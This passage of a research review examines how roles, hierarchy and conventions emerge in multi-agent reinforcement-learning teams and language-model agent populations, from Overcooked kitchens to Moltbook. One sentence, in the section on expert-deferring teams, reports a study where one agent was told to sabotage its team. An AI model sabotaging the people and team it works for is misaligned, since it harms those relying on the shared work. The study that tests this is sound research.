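| Effort of the less busy courier | Score of the worse district | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Effort of the busier courier | Score of the better district | 1 | 1 | 0 |

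If the couriers can't split their day, the gain in the second row is also 0.5, because two couriers who act alike leave one district unserved. More generally, Amir and colleagues prove that a Schur-concave T gives no gain in the continuous case, whatever U is. A strictly Schur-convex T gives a gain if U rises with every task's score, unless the best uniform plan sends everyone to the same task.

Trained agents behaved as the theory predicted. With four agents and four tasks, the gains after 12 million training steps matched the calculated values. When agents had to travel to goals, they showed a gain only if the best agent's effort determined each goal's score and the team's reward was the lowest or the average score. The theory also predicted which rewards would favour specialists in a game of tag and a football drill. The researchers then built HetGPS, a program that adjusts the reward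 to maximise the gain. It produced a convex T and a concave U, as the theory predicts.

### Workplaces that favour specialists

The layout of the environment can matter as much as the reward. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen. With enough room and equipment, both agents can work as generalists, each making whole soups. If they have to queue for a single pot, it may be better for one to load it while the other serves.

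The researchers adapted Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs on more processors. For two agents, their estimate of task parallelizability is

S = 1 / Σ [f(i) / s(i)]

Here, f(i) is subtask i's share of the total time, and s(i) is 2 if both agents can do the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. Suppose cooking takes half the time and nothing else causes a queue. With one pot, S is 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33, so a second generalist makes the team a third faster. With two pots, S is 2. The lower S is, the more the agents should specialise.

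Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this in 3,200 kitchens. They scored specialisation from 0, when both agents did the same actions equally often, to 1, when they had no actions in common. The average correlation between S and specialisation was −0.49. In a second test, where every kitchen had the same 5-by-5 grid, it was −0.67. In about 91% of test cases, a classifier correctly predicted whether a pair would specialise. Agents specialised less when the kitchen had a second pot, and more when it had narrow passages or the recipe had more ingredients.

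S measures only what a second generalist would add, and the formula has no term for how fast a pair of specialists would be. A low value therefore shows that generalists gain little from working side by side, but it doesn't show that specialists would do better.

A division of labour may also leave one agent with almost nothing to do. The agents then behave very differently, but few designers would call this useful specialisation. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* describes a pair of agents in an Overcooked kitchen where both could reach everything. The pair earned a high reward although one agent chose to wait in 72% of its decisions. The other did nearly all the work, and they never handed each other an item. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) had already reported teams with one active and one "lazy" agent.

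### Early methods for producing roles

In 2020, two projects built role formation into the training method. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, represented each agent's role by a point in a three-dimensional space, which a network computed from what the agent could currently observe. Another network turned the role into a policy, so agents with similar roles acted alike and learned from one another's experience. Training minimised the sum

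L = L(reward) + 0.0001 × L(identity) + 0.01 × L(specialisation)

The first term is the usual error in Q-learning. The second is small when an agent's past behaviour reveals its role, which discourages agents from changing roles at every moment. The third penalises pairs of agents that have different roles but behave alike.

The researchers tested ROMA on battles in the video game StarCraft II. One team had a medical aircraft and two types of soldier. The roles were random at first, but after training they matched the three types of unit. On a scale from 0 to 1, behaviour differed by 0.96 between types and by 0.08 within a type. Without the two added terms, the team never won on this map. The game had practically supplied these roles, since only the aircraft could heal. More interestingly, ten identical soldiers also developed roles, which depended on position at the start of the battle and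 later mainly on health. The healthiest moved forward to draw fire while the injured shot from a distance.

*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) created roles by restricting what agents could do. The system first learned to predict the effects of each action, then grouped actions with similar effects into clusters. The designers chose the number of clusters, and each cluster became a role. Every few steps, an agent selected a role and could then use only the actions in that role's cluster. On a map where all enemies were the same, the clusters were attacking, advancing and retreating.

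RODE beat the rival methods on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps, including all nine of the harder ones, but it usually learned more slowly on the five easy maps. With random actions in each role, RODE did no better than QMIX. The benefit therefore came from grouping actions by their effects, not just from giving each agent fewer choices. RODE fixed these groups after the first 50,000 steps of a training run that usually lasted two million, so agents could then change roles but not create new ones.

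Designers can encourage roles more lightly by controlling how much agents' behaviour differs without deciding what each agent should do. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) report in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that roles emerged under such control in team play and improved the results.

### Coordination graphs that change with the situation

A role can also consist of a position in a network. In a coordination graph, a link between two agents means that they choose their actions jointly. The value of the whole team's action is

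Q = Σ qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum covers every agent i and its action aᵢ, and the second covers every linked pair. If couriers D and E are linked, the team can learn that the combination "D north, E south" is valuable, which their separate rankings could not represent.

If every agent is linked to every other, a large team can't reliably find its best joint action. In *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, Yang and colleagues therefore allowed only graphs without loops, for which a computer can find the best joint action exactly and quickly. One version used trees, which connect n agents with n − 1 links. The designers left the team to learn which tree to use in each situation, and ten agents can form 100 million different trees.

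The learned graphs matched what the tasks required. In one test, 21 agents had to coordinate within random groups of three, and the system learned to place 14 links inside the groups, the most that a tree allows. In another, ten agents with a short range of vision chased three faster opponents. At first they formed three clusters, one for each opponent. Later, when only one agent could see two opponents at once, most of the others linked to it.

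That agent was in effect a scout, although nobody had defined such a role. Fixed graphs were less adaptable. A line of links worked well for sensors that had to cooperate with their neighbours, but poorly on several other tasks. The learned organisation reached the third degree of departure because it combined links that the designers had defined, but it could never link three agents in a triangle, even if that would have been useful.

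### Language models trained on a team reward

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of language-model agents without a leader, roles or a fixed order of turns. Each agent was a copy of the same small model and worked on its own copy of the problem. It could send messages to its teammates whenever it liked, and could choose whether to read theirs. All agents received the reward

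R = S × (1 − 0.25 × c)

where S is 1 if at least one agent found the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and c is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. Eight teams attempted each problem. Training made the agents more likely to repeat what the better teams had written, without estimating what any single agent had contributed.

In one task, the agents searched a branching maze for an exit. Every junction had three doors, and all agents saw them in the same order, so those with similar habits searched the same rooms. As with the couriers, an agent was most useful when it went where the others did not. Three agents that choose among three doors at random cover all three only 22% of the time. The agents trained together shared their discoveries, which cut repeated work by nearly half. They solved up to 9.4 percentage points more problems than the same number of agents trained to work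 alone.

These agents developed complementary roles even though they shared a network. They got new random names for every problem, so a role could not become attached to a name. The differences between them must have come from their separate histories and messages. The prompt did guide them somewhat by suggesting useful kinds of messages.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) specified more of the organisation. A chief executive agent hired up to eight specialists and wrote their job descriptions. All of them shared one model and one reward, and a time limit made parallel work worthwhile. In software-building tasks, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires during the first 80 training steps to 11% by the end of training at step 200. In tests outside training, the share of titles containing "lead" also rose, from about 2% to 8.2%.

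The lead was the most-contacted agent in 78% of teams, and specialists read its work log 15 times as often as a peer's. The lead also made twice as many production tool calls as the other specialists, who extended and checked what it had built, so it was not mainly a manager summarising their work.

### Whether the designer had already built the roles in

None of the specifications described a scout or a lead engineer, so these roles count as unspecified under the definition in the first section. But a designer can build a role into the reward or the environment without writing it down. For example, the couriers' payoff table makes it clear that one should go north and the other south.

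The theories of Amir and colleagues and of Mieczkowski and colleagues strengthen this objection, because they can often predict before training whether agents will specialise. A designer can also use HetGPS to search for a reward that makes them specialise. Neither theory predicts which of two identical agents will take which role, but if D and E swap places, the roles themselves stay the same, so this is only the first degree of departure. A stronger claim must therefore be about what the roles consist of.

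Training many teams that differ only in their random starting points would test whether the reward determines how they divide the work. If some teams divided it by district and others by type of parcel, and both earned about the same, the reward could not have determined either arrangement. Mieczkowski and colleagues ran five or ten training runs per configuration but analysed the most successful, so their results can't answer this question.

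Another test is to remove whatever the designer added to encourage roles. In that battle, ROMA failed without its two extra terms, which shows how much its roles depended on them. In Avalon-M1, the designers penalised the chief executive for hiring fewer agents than the budget allowed. The penalty helps explain the size of the teams, but not why they gained leads. The model's earlier training data probably described lead engineers, and the model already hired a few at the start of this training. Training made the role more common and may have shaped what the lead did, but it didn't introduce the idea. Removing leads from the demonstrations used before reinforcement learning would show how much the model relied on those examples.

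The best evidence against a built-in role comes from kitchens where agents specialised even though, according to S, generalists would have been faster. This happened more often as the number of possible situations grew. If the prediction was right, the agents did not learn the arrangement that the reward favoured. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialising makes learning easier because each agent has fewer routes and tools to master. But S does not account for the time two generalists lose to coordination, so some of those kitchens may have suited specialists.

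## Language-model agents that choose their own roles

The agents in the previous section acquired their roles through training, which changed their weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds. A team of language models can also change how it divides its work without any change to its weights. Each model generates its next words based on its context, which is all the text it has been given and can include what other agents have just done.

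Suppose three copies of one model have to plan a street festival. The first reads the task and writes a budget. The second reads the task and the budget, finds nothing about safety, and writes a safety plan. The third reads the task and both documents and adds nothing. The copies have the same weights but take different roles because they read different texts. Unlike the automated searches over agent graphs described earlier, this process needs no optimiser. The agents start each new task afresh unless something carries text over from the previous one.

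### Whether adapting in context counts as learning

This ability is usually called in-context learning. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), the term originally meant that a language model uses knowledge from its training to work out and perform a new task from its context alone, such as a few solved examples. The idea predates the term. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces "fixed-weight learning" to the early 1990s and describes a 2001 network that performed regression on examples in its input.

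One mathematical result supports the word "learning". A language model consists largely of blocks, in which an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes it to a small neural network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that reading a context has the same effect on a block's output as removing the context and slightly changing the small network's weights. The basic algebra is short. Let a be the attention layer's output without the context, d what the context adds to it, and W the first set of weights in the small network. Then

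W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / |a|²) a

because aᵀa equals |a|². The second term in the brackets acts as a temporary change to the weights. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position in the text and to more realistic blocks, and check it on simple regression tasks.

The equation holds for any text, even text that makes the agent's work worse, so it doesn't settle the question. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats in-context learning as inference about which of the model's existing concepts fit the context. On that account, an agent that becomes a safety officer has selected a role the model had already learned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in-context learning also differs from training because information from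 one call reaches the next only if the system adds it to the prompt.

The first section described a learning agent as one that improves through experience. The experience may be stored in weights or in text, but it has to improve later work. An agent that turns to safety because the budget is finished has only reacted to new information, as a driver does at a red light. One could test for learning by deleting all the text that agents carry from one task to the next and seeing whether the team gets worse.

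A team in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) would probably pass this test. One of its three members, o3-mini, read transcripts of the team's attempts at 15 competition problems and proposed changes to the roles, the phases of discussion and who took part in each phase. When the team used a new strategy to solve the problem that had prompted it, the team tried the strategy on five other problems. The researchers' procedure kept up to ten strategies, which the team then applied unchanged to new problems. A second team learned from 25 science questions. One of its strategies made Gemini 2.5 Flash the final auditor, which had to recover sound claims that the others had overlooked.

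On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the first team averaged 66.7% correct. Its best member averaged 48.8% alone, and o3-mini reached 58.7% when it played every role with about the same computation. Always picking the best of the members' separate answers would have scored 59.0%, so the discussions produced some solutions no member had found alone. The second team's lead over a single model playing every role was much smaller, at 72.8% to 72.1%.

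No weights changed, but the written strategies preserved what had worked, so this counts as learning in the sense used here. It also counts as reorganisation because it produced an explicit plan that one member had edited.

### Four ways to divide the work

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested how much agents should organise themselves. The three series of experiments covered eight language models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. They total 20,810 tasks, although the abstract gives 25,000. The main comparison is between four coordination protocols. The table includes the scores from a pilot with eight agents.

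| Protocol | How agents get their roles | What they can see beforehand | Model calls | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles and phases, and the others work in parallel | The coordinator's plan | 9 | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents take turns in a fixed order, and each chooses a role or abstains | The finished work of all earlier agents | 8 | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce an intended role at once, then make a final choice | Everyone's intentions | 16 | 0.510 |
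| Shared | All agents choose at once | Roles that agents took on earlier tasks | 8 | 0.503 |

The tasks had four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks, such as a security review of a programming interface, stayed within one field, and those at the second level combined two. Tasks at the third level, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, had phases that depended on one another. The hardest tasks involved conflicting interests and had no single correct answer, as when a chief executive, a legal department and a finance director disagree about resources.

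A separate language model marked each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score was

Q = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + readiness) / 16

so it could range from 0.25 to 1. The judge also marked relevance to the organisation's mission, which did not enter Q.

The pilot used GPT-4.1-mini on the two hardest task levels, and the Sequential protocol scored 44% higher than Shared. Dochkina then compared the pilot's two best protocols on third-level tasks, with 16 agents and 120 tasks per model.

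| Model | Sequential | Coordinator | Sequential's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | 12.2% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lead is about 1.7 of the judge's 16 points. It is consistent across the three models, but one judge, GPT-5.4, gave all these marks. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour long answers, which could help Sequential if its agents keep adding to what the others have written. No people marked the solutions, and all the tasks were synthetic. Dochkina is the study's only author, so a repeat of the comparison by another group, on real work, would be valuable.

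### Free choice or a better view

Dochkina concludes that designers should give agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model, but no roles. However, agents in Sequential both choose their own roles and see the finished work of earlier agents, while agents in Coordinator do neither. The experiment had no team that was assigned roles but could also see earlier agents' finished work, so one can't tell which difference produced Sequential's lead.

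The pilot suggests that seeing finished work mattered more than choosing roles. Agents also chose their own roles under Broadcast and Shared, but without seeing any finished work, and both protocols scored well below Coordinator. This fits Dochkina's explanation that intentions may change and old roles may not suit the new task, whereas finished work shows what the team still needs. Dochkina compares Sequential to a sports draft, in which each team picks with full knowledge of the earlier picks. A draft also needs an order of picks, which the designer still fixes in Sequential.

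A smaller test with eight agents compared free and fixed roles more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles and 0.574 when their roles were fixed, a gain of 3.5% from free choice. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, a loss of 9.6%. Dochkina infers that agents below some threshold of capability need a rigid structure.

Two models are too few to establish a threshold, and the paper gives no measure of spread for these four scores. Low capability doesn't fully explain the reversal either, since GLM-5 gained 12.2% from Sequential in the larger comparison and the small GPT-4.1-mini also did best under Sequential. Dochkina suggests that capable models abstain when they should, and Claude abstained in 8.6% of cases compared with 0.8% for GLM-5. But the paper also reports that models below the threshold abstain too much.

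Dochkina also cites Claude's scores, 0.689 in networks with fixed roles and 0.875 under Sequential, as evidence that freedom helps strong models. The same reasoning would imply that freedom harmed DeepSeek v3.2, which scored 0.978 in those networks and 0.829 under Sequential. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the effect of free choice, because the networks also had twice as many agents and a different structure.

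### Role names and shallow hierarchies

Dochkina reports that eight agents invented 5,006 unique roles, but this counts names, so "security architect" and "cloud security architect" would be two roles even if the agents did the same work. Teams of 64 agents produced 5,010 names, only four more. If the names reflected a finer division of labour in larger teams, the increase should have been larger. A judge could count the distinct functions by sorting the contributions by what they do, with the role names removed.

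In the larger teams, 54% of the names occurred only once. The first section defined a role as a part that different agents can fill, so a name that one agent uses once is closer to a description of that agent's contribution. Dochkina regards the turnover as a strength, because a language model can change its specialism freely. But it also means no lasting set of roles formed. The most stable part of the organisation was the order of turns, which the designer had chosen.

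The evidence for spontaneous hierarchy is weaker still. Dochkina measured hierarchy depth as the longest chain of agents that depend on one another, so a flat team has a depth of 1. The average depth was 1.22, 1.06, 1.30 and 1.56 across the four levels of task difficulty, from easiest to hardest. It did not rise steadily with difficulty, and it stayed well below 2 even on the hardest tasks. Dependence also doesn't imply authority, since an agent may use another's budget figures without taking orders from it.

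Abstention is a better example of something the agents decided themselves. In one test, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing under Sequential had chosen to withdraw (a caption gives 38% instead), while under Coordinator the coordinator had excluded all 60. In teams of 256 agents, about 45% were idle. These teams cost 4.6 times as much as teams of 64, and quality was about the same (0.967 versus 0.964). However, this test used only the easiest tasks, which had three to five steps and left most agents little to do.

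Dochkina also removed agents, or replaced a quarter of them with another model, and found that quality recovered within one round. But those agents worked in networks the designer had laid out, so the result doesn't show that teams with self-chosen roles are robust.

### What happens when designers remove the roles

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of roles. Each team had three agents, a fixed order of turns and a fixed number of model calls. In one version, the agents had instructions to plan, solve or review. In the other, all three had the same prompt, which asked for their best answer so far.

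The agents without roles did not divide the work. When they used the model gemma-4 on competition mathematics, all three gave their own final answer in 97.4% of first rounds, which never happened with roles. Yet the two teams' first submitted answers were equally accurate. After a wrong first answer, the team without roles later found the right one in 60.9% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles.

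Much of this gap came from the reviewer's power to withhold an answer. The team could submit only answers the reviewer approved. An evaluator that knew the solution checked each submission and returned a hint if it was wrong, so the team got fewer hints when the reviewer refused, which it often did. In a follow-up on 400 problems, the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted every answer, and recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. A designer who writes a reviewer's role may therefore give that agent more authority than intended. Yang and colleagues add that a strict reviewer can be useful when evaluations are expensive or unreliable.

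These agents took turns and could read one another's work, much like those under Sequential, but they did not specialise. This is probably because their prompt called for answers, while Dochkina's protocol included an instruction to select a role. Agents may therefore choose roles only when instructed to.

Different models can develop distinct habits without that instruction. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, gave groups of agents a project brief and a two-line prompt that contained only the agents' names. Two other models then coded each message for behaviours such as leading and agreeing. On a measure where 1 means identical profiles, pairs of agents averaged 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of copies of the same model. This is a reason to doubt that thousands of role names in a single-model team reflect equally varied behaviour. However, El Kandoussi tested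 copies of only one model and did not measure the quality of the work.

The mixed groups also contained a model that always failed. The other models took over or redistributed its tasks only five times in 21 runs.

### When assigned work does better

Letting agents choose their own subtasks can make a team slower and more error-prone when they work on the same files. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming subtasks. The median team worked at 1.36 times the speed of a single agent when subtasks were assigned, but at 0.88 times when agents chose their own. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19, because agents overwrote one another's files and began subtasks too early. Free choice reduced the time teams spent waiting for their slowest member, since other agents could take over unfinished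 work. However, designers often don't know in advance which subtasks depend on others, as the researchers did here.

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that combined assignment with free choice. A lead agent drew up a shared chart of subtasks and their dependencies. Workers could propose new subtasks and claim any that were ready, but only the lead could reassign stalled work. The table gives averages over three kinds of programming and data-analysis task. The token figures cover only successful runs.

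| Team | Accuracy | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chart that agents could change | 80% | 148 |
| No leader | 74% | 419 |
| Leader who assigned all work | 70% | 379 |
| Chart fixed at the start | 58% | 297 |
| Fixed job roles (MetaGPT) | 34% | 397 |

The lead over the leaderless team could be due to chance, but the reduction in tokens is clear. The benefit of being able to change the chart depended on the task. When agents extended a library whose functions the researchers had listed in advance, teams with a fixed chart were just as accurate as teams that could change it, at 40%. When agents had to find bugs, teams that could change the chart scored 100%, while those with a fixed chart scored 44%.

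To organise themselves well, agents also have to use one another's strengths. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four different models discuss each problem for four rounds without roles and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and the other members' views. This made them worse at using expertise, but it also protected the team when one member was told to sabotage it.

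The right amount of central control varies with the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared 260 configurations with equal computation in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator outperformed a single agent by 80.8%. On web browsing, decentralised teams outperformed a single agent by 9.2%. On sequential planning, every type of team did worse than a single agent. The teams had fixed structures, so the results show which structures would be worth choosing but not whether agents would choose them.

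*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 settings, from wholly centralised to wholly decentralised, and an intermediate setting beat both ends in five of six cases. This is weak evidence that the best organisation lies between full control and full freedom, because 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate. If all 15 were equally good, an intermediate one would still come first by chance in an average of 5.2 out of six cases. The results better support the paper's other conclusion, that no single setting was best for every type of task.

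### Whether newer models need less structure

The later experiments don't show free choice becoming more useful as models improve, as it should if Dochkina's threshold is real. Mieczkowski and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both of their studies. Assigned work did best in one study and a chart that workers could change did best in the other, so the protocols and tasks also mattered.

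Agachan and colleagues compared flat and hierarchical teams of more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hierarchical team's reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and each forced revision was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in clarity. But both teams had the same roles, so this is evidence against one kind of authority rather than against assigned roles.

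Models that train together may even move towards more hierarchy. Zarov and colleagues show that before leads became common in Avalon-M1, every specialist in a typical team reported directly to the chief executive. Leads are more likely to help by relieving the chief executive of some communication than by reducing the number of links. The researchers note that a hierarchy needs far fewer links than a team in which everyone talks to everyone, but the early teams already had that advantage because each specialist needed only one link.

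A direct test of the threshold would run weaker and stronger models through Sequential with self-chosen roles and again with assigned ones, showing each agent the same amount of finished work in both runs. If the advantage of self-chosen roles grew with the model's ability, Dochkina's explanation would have much better support.

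## Agent populations that were given no common organisation

The teams in the previous section had a joint task and a procedure for working on it. Other language-model agents only share a space, such as a game world or a website, without being told who should do what. Patterns can still form among them. In *Agensh* (2026), workers had a common task but identical prompts, and in groups of 128 they began to specialise. Without a specified organisation to compare such patterns against, one has to look for the designer's influence in the prompts, the software and the agents' surroundings.

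### Villages in Minecraft

The company Altera put groups of 30 agents into villages in the video game Minecraft. *Project Sid* (2024) describes three runs of each kind of village, each lasting 20 minutes, or about one day in the game. All agents had the same personality and the same goal of surviving and building an efficient village. Nobody assigned the agents occupations, but they all started with a memory of where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave full of ores and the town hall.

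Every 5 to 10 seconds, a language model reviewed each agent's current goal, using a prompt that included summaries of what the other agents were doing. After the run, GPT-4o read each agent's goals in sets of five and named an occupation for each set, such as farmer, miner, guard or blacksmith. Most agents kept the same occupation. When the researchers removed the social-awareness module, which let agents form profiles of one another, the agents' occupations became more alike and did not last. The agents therefore needed information about one another to divide the work.

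Some of the stability came from the prompt, which told each agent to keep its goal unless it had achieved it. The prompt also forbade agents to become builders. The labels were somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4o classed an agent that planned automated farms as an engineer, though according to the report "farmer" would also have fitted. But agents with different occupations did behave differently, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences. This shows that agents acted on their goals, but it doesn't show that the division of labour helped the village.

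These occupations reach the fourth degree of departure, but that means little, since the designers had specified almost nothing about who should do what.

Other experiments in the project gave the agents much more structure. In one, 25 agents lived under a constitution with a 20% tax, and a special agent turned their suggestions into amendments and held a vote. When three agents campaigned against the tax, the voters lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell from about 20% of agents' belongings to 9%. When the researchers froze the constitution, payments stayed the same. The agents changed a rule, but through a procedure the designers had written. In another experiment, 20 of 500 agents had instructions to spread a parody religion. The number of converts was still growing after two hours, but it included any agent that used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster".

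Later work reports steadier divisions of labour. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents with identical skills specialised without central coordination and scored 0.972 on a measure of how fixed their division of labour had become. Agents with complementary skills specialised faster and scored 0.985.

### How a population settles on one letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play a naming game. At each step, the program picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last five games. The prompt described a game with one other player and did not mention a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across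 the group.

The populations still agreed on a letter. With three of the four models, all agents were using the same one by about round 15. Agents running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agreed at a similar speed. Once a population had settled on a letter, its agents usually kept using it indefinitely.

Different runs ended with different letters, but some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. By their third game, they chose it 56.3% of the time because of how they reacted to failure. After failing first with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing in the opposite order, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing single agents without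 any history would not have revealed this bias.

The researchers then added committed agents that always used the letter the population had not adopted. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. The set-up may explain part of this range, because agents running the model with the 2% threshold had a memory of only three games instead of five, which probably made them easier to convert.

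These populations formed a convention but not an organisation, because a convention settles which of several equally good options everybody takes without creating roles, links or authority. In the naming game, all agents did the same thing, their partners changed at random, and they could not recognise one another, so the committed agents had influence but no authority. The couriers from the first section would have a convention if they all came to use the same name for a meeting place, and C would have the beginnings of a role if they also came to expect C to set the time of the meeting.

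### Groups, leaders and reciprocity on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Its designers gave the agents profiles, a voting system and communities for different topics, but no roles or joint goal. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program on their owner's computer. Once the owner installs Moltbook, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from the site and carries it out.

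*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Half of the site's 5,400 communities had at most two posts. Of the 863 communities with at least ten posts, only 12 kept to a topic, and posts in the chess community were about subjects other than chess. Among agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting before the last two days of the period. This figure probably overstates how many left for good, because an agent that posted once a week could count as having stopped.

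Lin and colleagues concluded that Moltbook's agents formed thematic communities without human help, but *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) notes that this earlier study examined descriptions written by the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that communities' descriptions had little to do with their posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that about 185,000 active agents showed many of the statistical regularities of human communities, such as a very unequal distribution of attention, but these regularities don't show that any agent has a lasting role.

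In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for leaders by drawing a network of comments and replies for each day. They ranked agents by PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents respond to it. They defined the top group as all the agents above the largest gap in the scores, and it never had more than nine members. The group's size is weak evidence about leadership by itself, because any ranking has a largest gap and so produces a top group. Its members changed from day to day, which is stronger evidence and suggests that the agents had no lasting leaders.

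Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. They infer that the agents had no shared view of who mattered. But about 60% of all posts on Moltbook received no comments, so most of the 30 unanswered posts may have been ignored for reasons unrelated to the question.

A few agents did dominate particular communities. In the five main communities studied in *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), the five most active agents in each accounted for 26% to 42% of the activity. However, agents that post a lot are not necessarily leaders. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's activity and its karma, the site's reputation score.

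Agents also rarely reciprocated contact. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 3.3% of links between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined reciprocity and sustained conversation in the first three and a half days. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that study's figure for reciprocated replies as about 19.7%. The two figures differ widely, but the studies covered different periods and may have counted different kinds of contact. Both figures are below the usual human range.

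Researchers disagree about whether agents adapted to the communities they joined. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents over a month and reports that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on local norms. Li, Li and Zhou found that agents' later posts moved no closer to their most popular earlier posts than they would have if the scores had been assigned at random. Agents may have responded to votes in other ways, such as by posting more. Communities can also come to differ without any agent changing, if each attracts agents that already write in a certain way. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) favours this explanation for differences in language, based on 100 days of data. Researchers could test it by assigning new agents to communities at random.

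### What the instructions and the owners contributed

Agents adapted much more clearly to the site's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after changes to these files.

| Change to the instructions | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on new agents' first day | Actions per new agent that day | 32.91 | 3.96 |
| Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
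| The same ban | Cryptocurrency's share of posts there | 40.5% | 35.7% |

The last two rows show why such comparisons need care. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but mostly because posting declined overall. Still, the general pattern is convincing. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in their checklist. So although Moltbook had no common organisation, it had something close to a coordination protocol, and changing that protocol changed the population's behaviour.

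People also intervened directly. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that a flaw in the site let people post as any agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found 106,916 owner accounts on the social network X, nearly all linked to just one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Their data covered only the registered agents that had public profiles. It also doesn't show that the owners were all different people, because 71% of the accounts had no description and only a default picture.

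Ning Li tried to separate human from autonomous activity by the rhythm of an agent's posts. The measure was the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Ning Li used the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts to judge whether a human was prompting it. An agent that posts every four hours has a CoV of 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours has the same average gap but a CoV above 1. Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of an agent on its automatic schedule and a CoV above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

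The second figure is doubtful. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent can post irregularly because somebody mentioned it, it reached a usage limit or its owner's laptop shut down. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active lasting agents, although many of these agents left less than a minute between actions, too little time for a person writing manually. Their measure, unlike Ning Li's, included comments, but it shows that irregular timing can come from a script.

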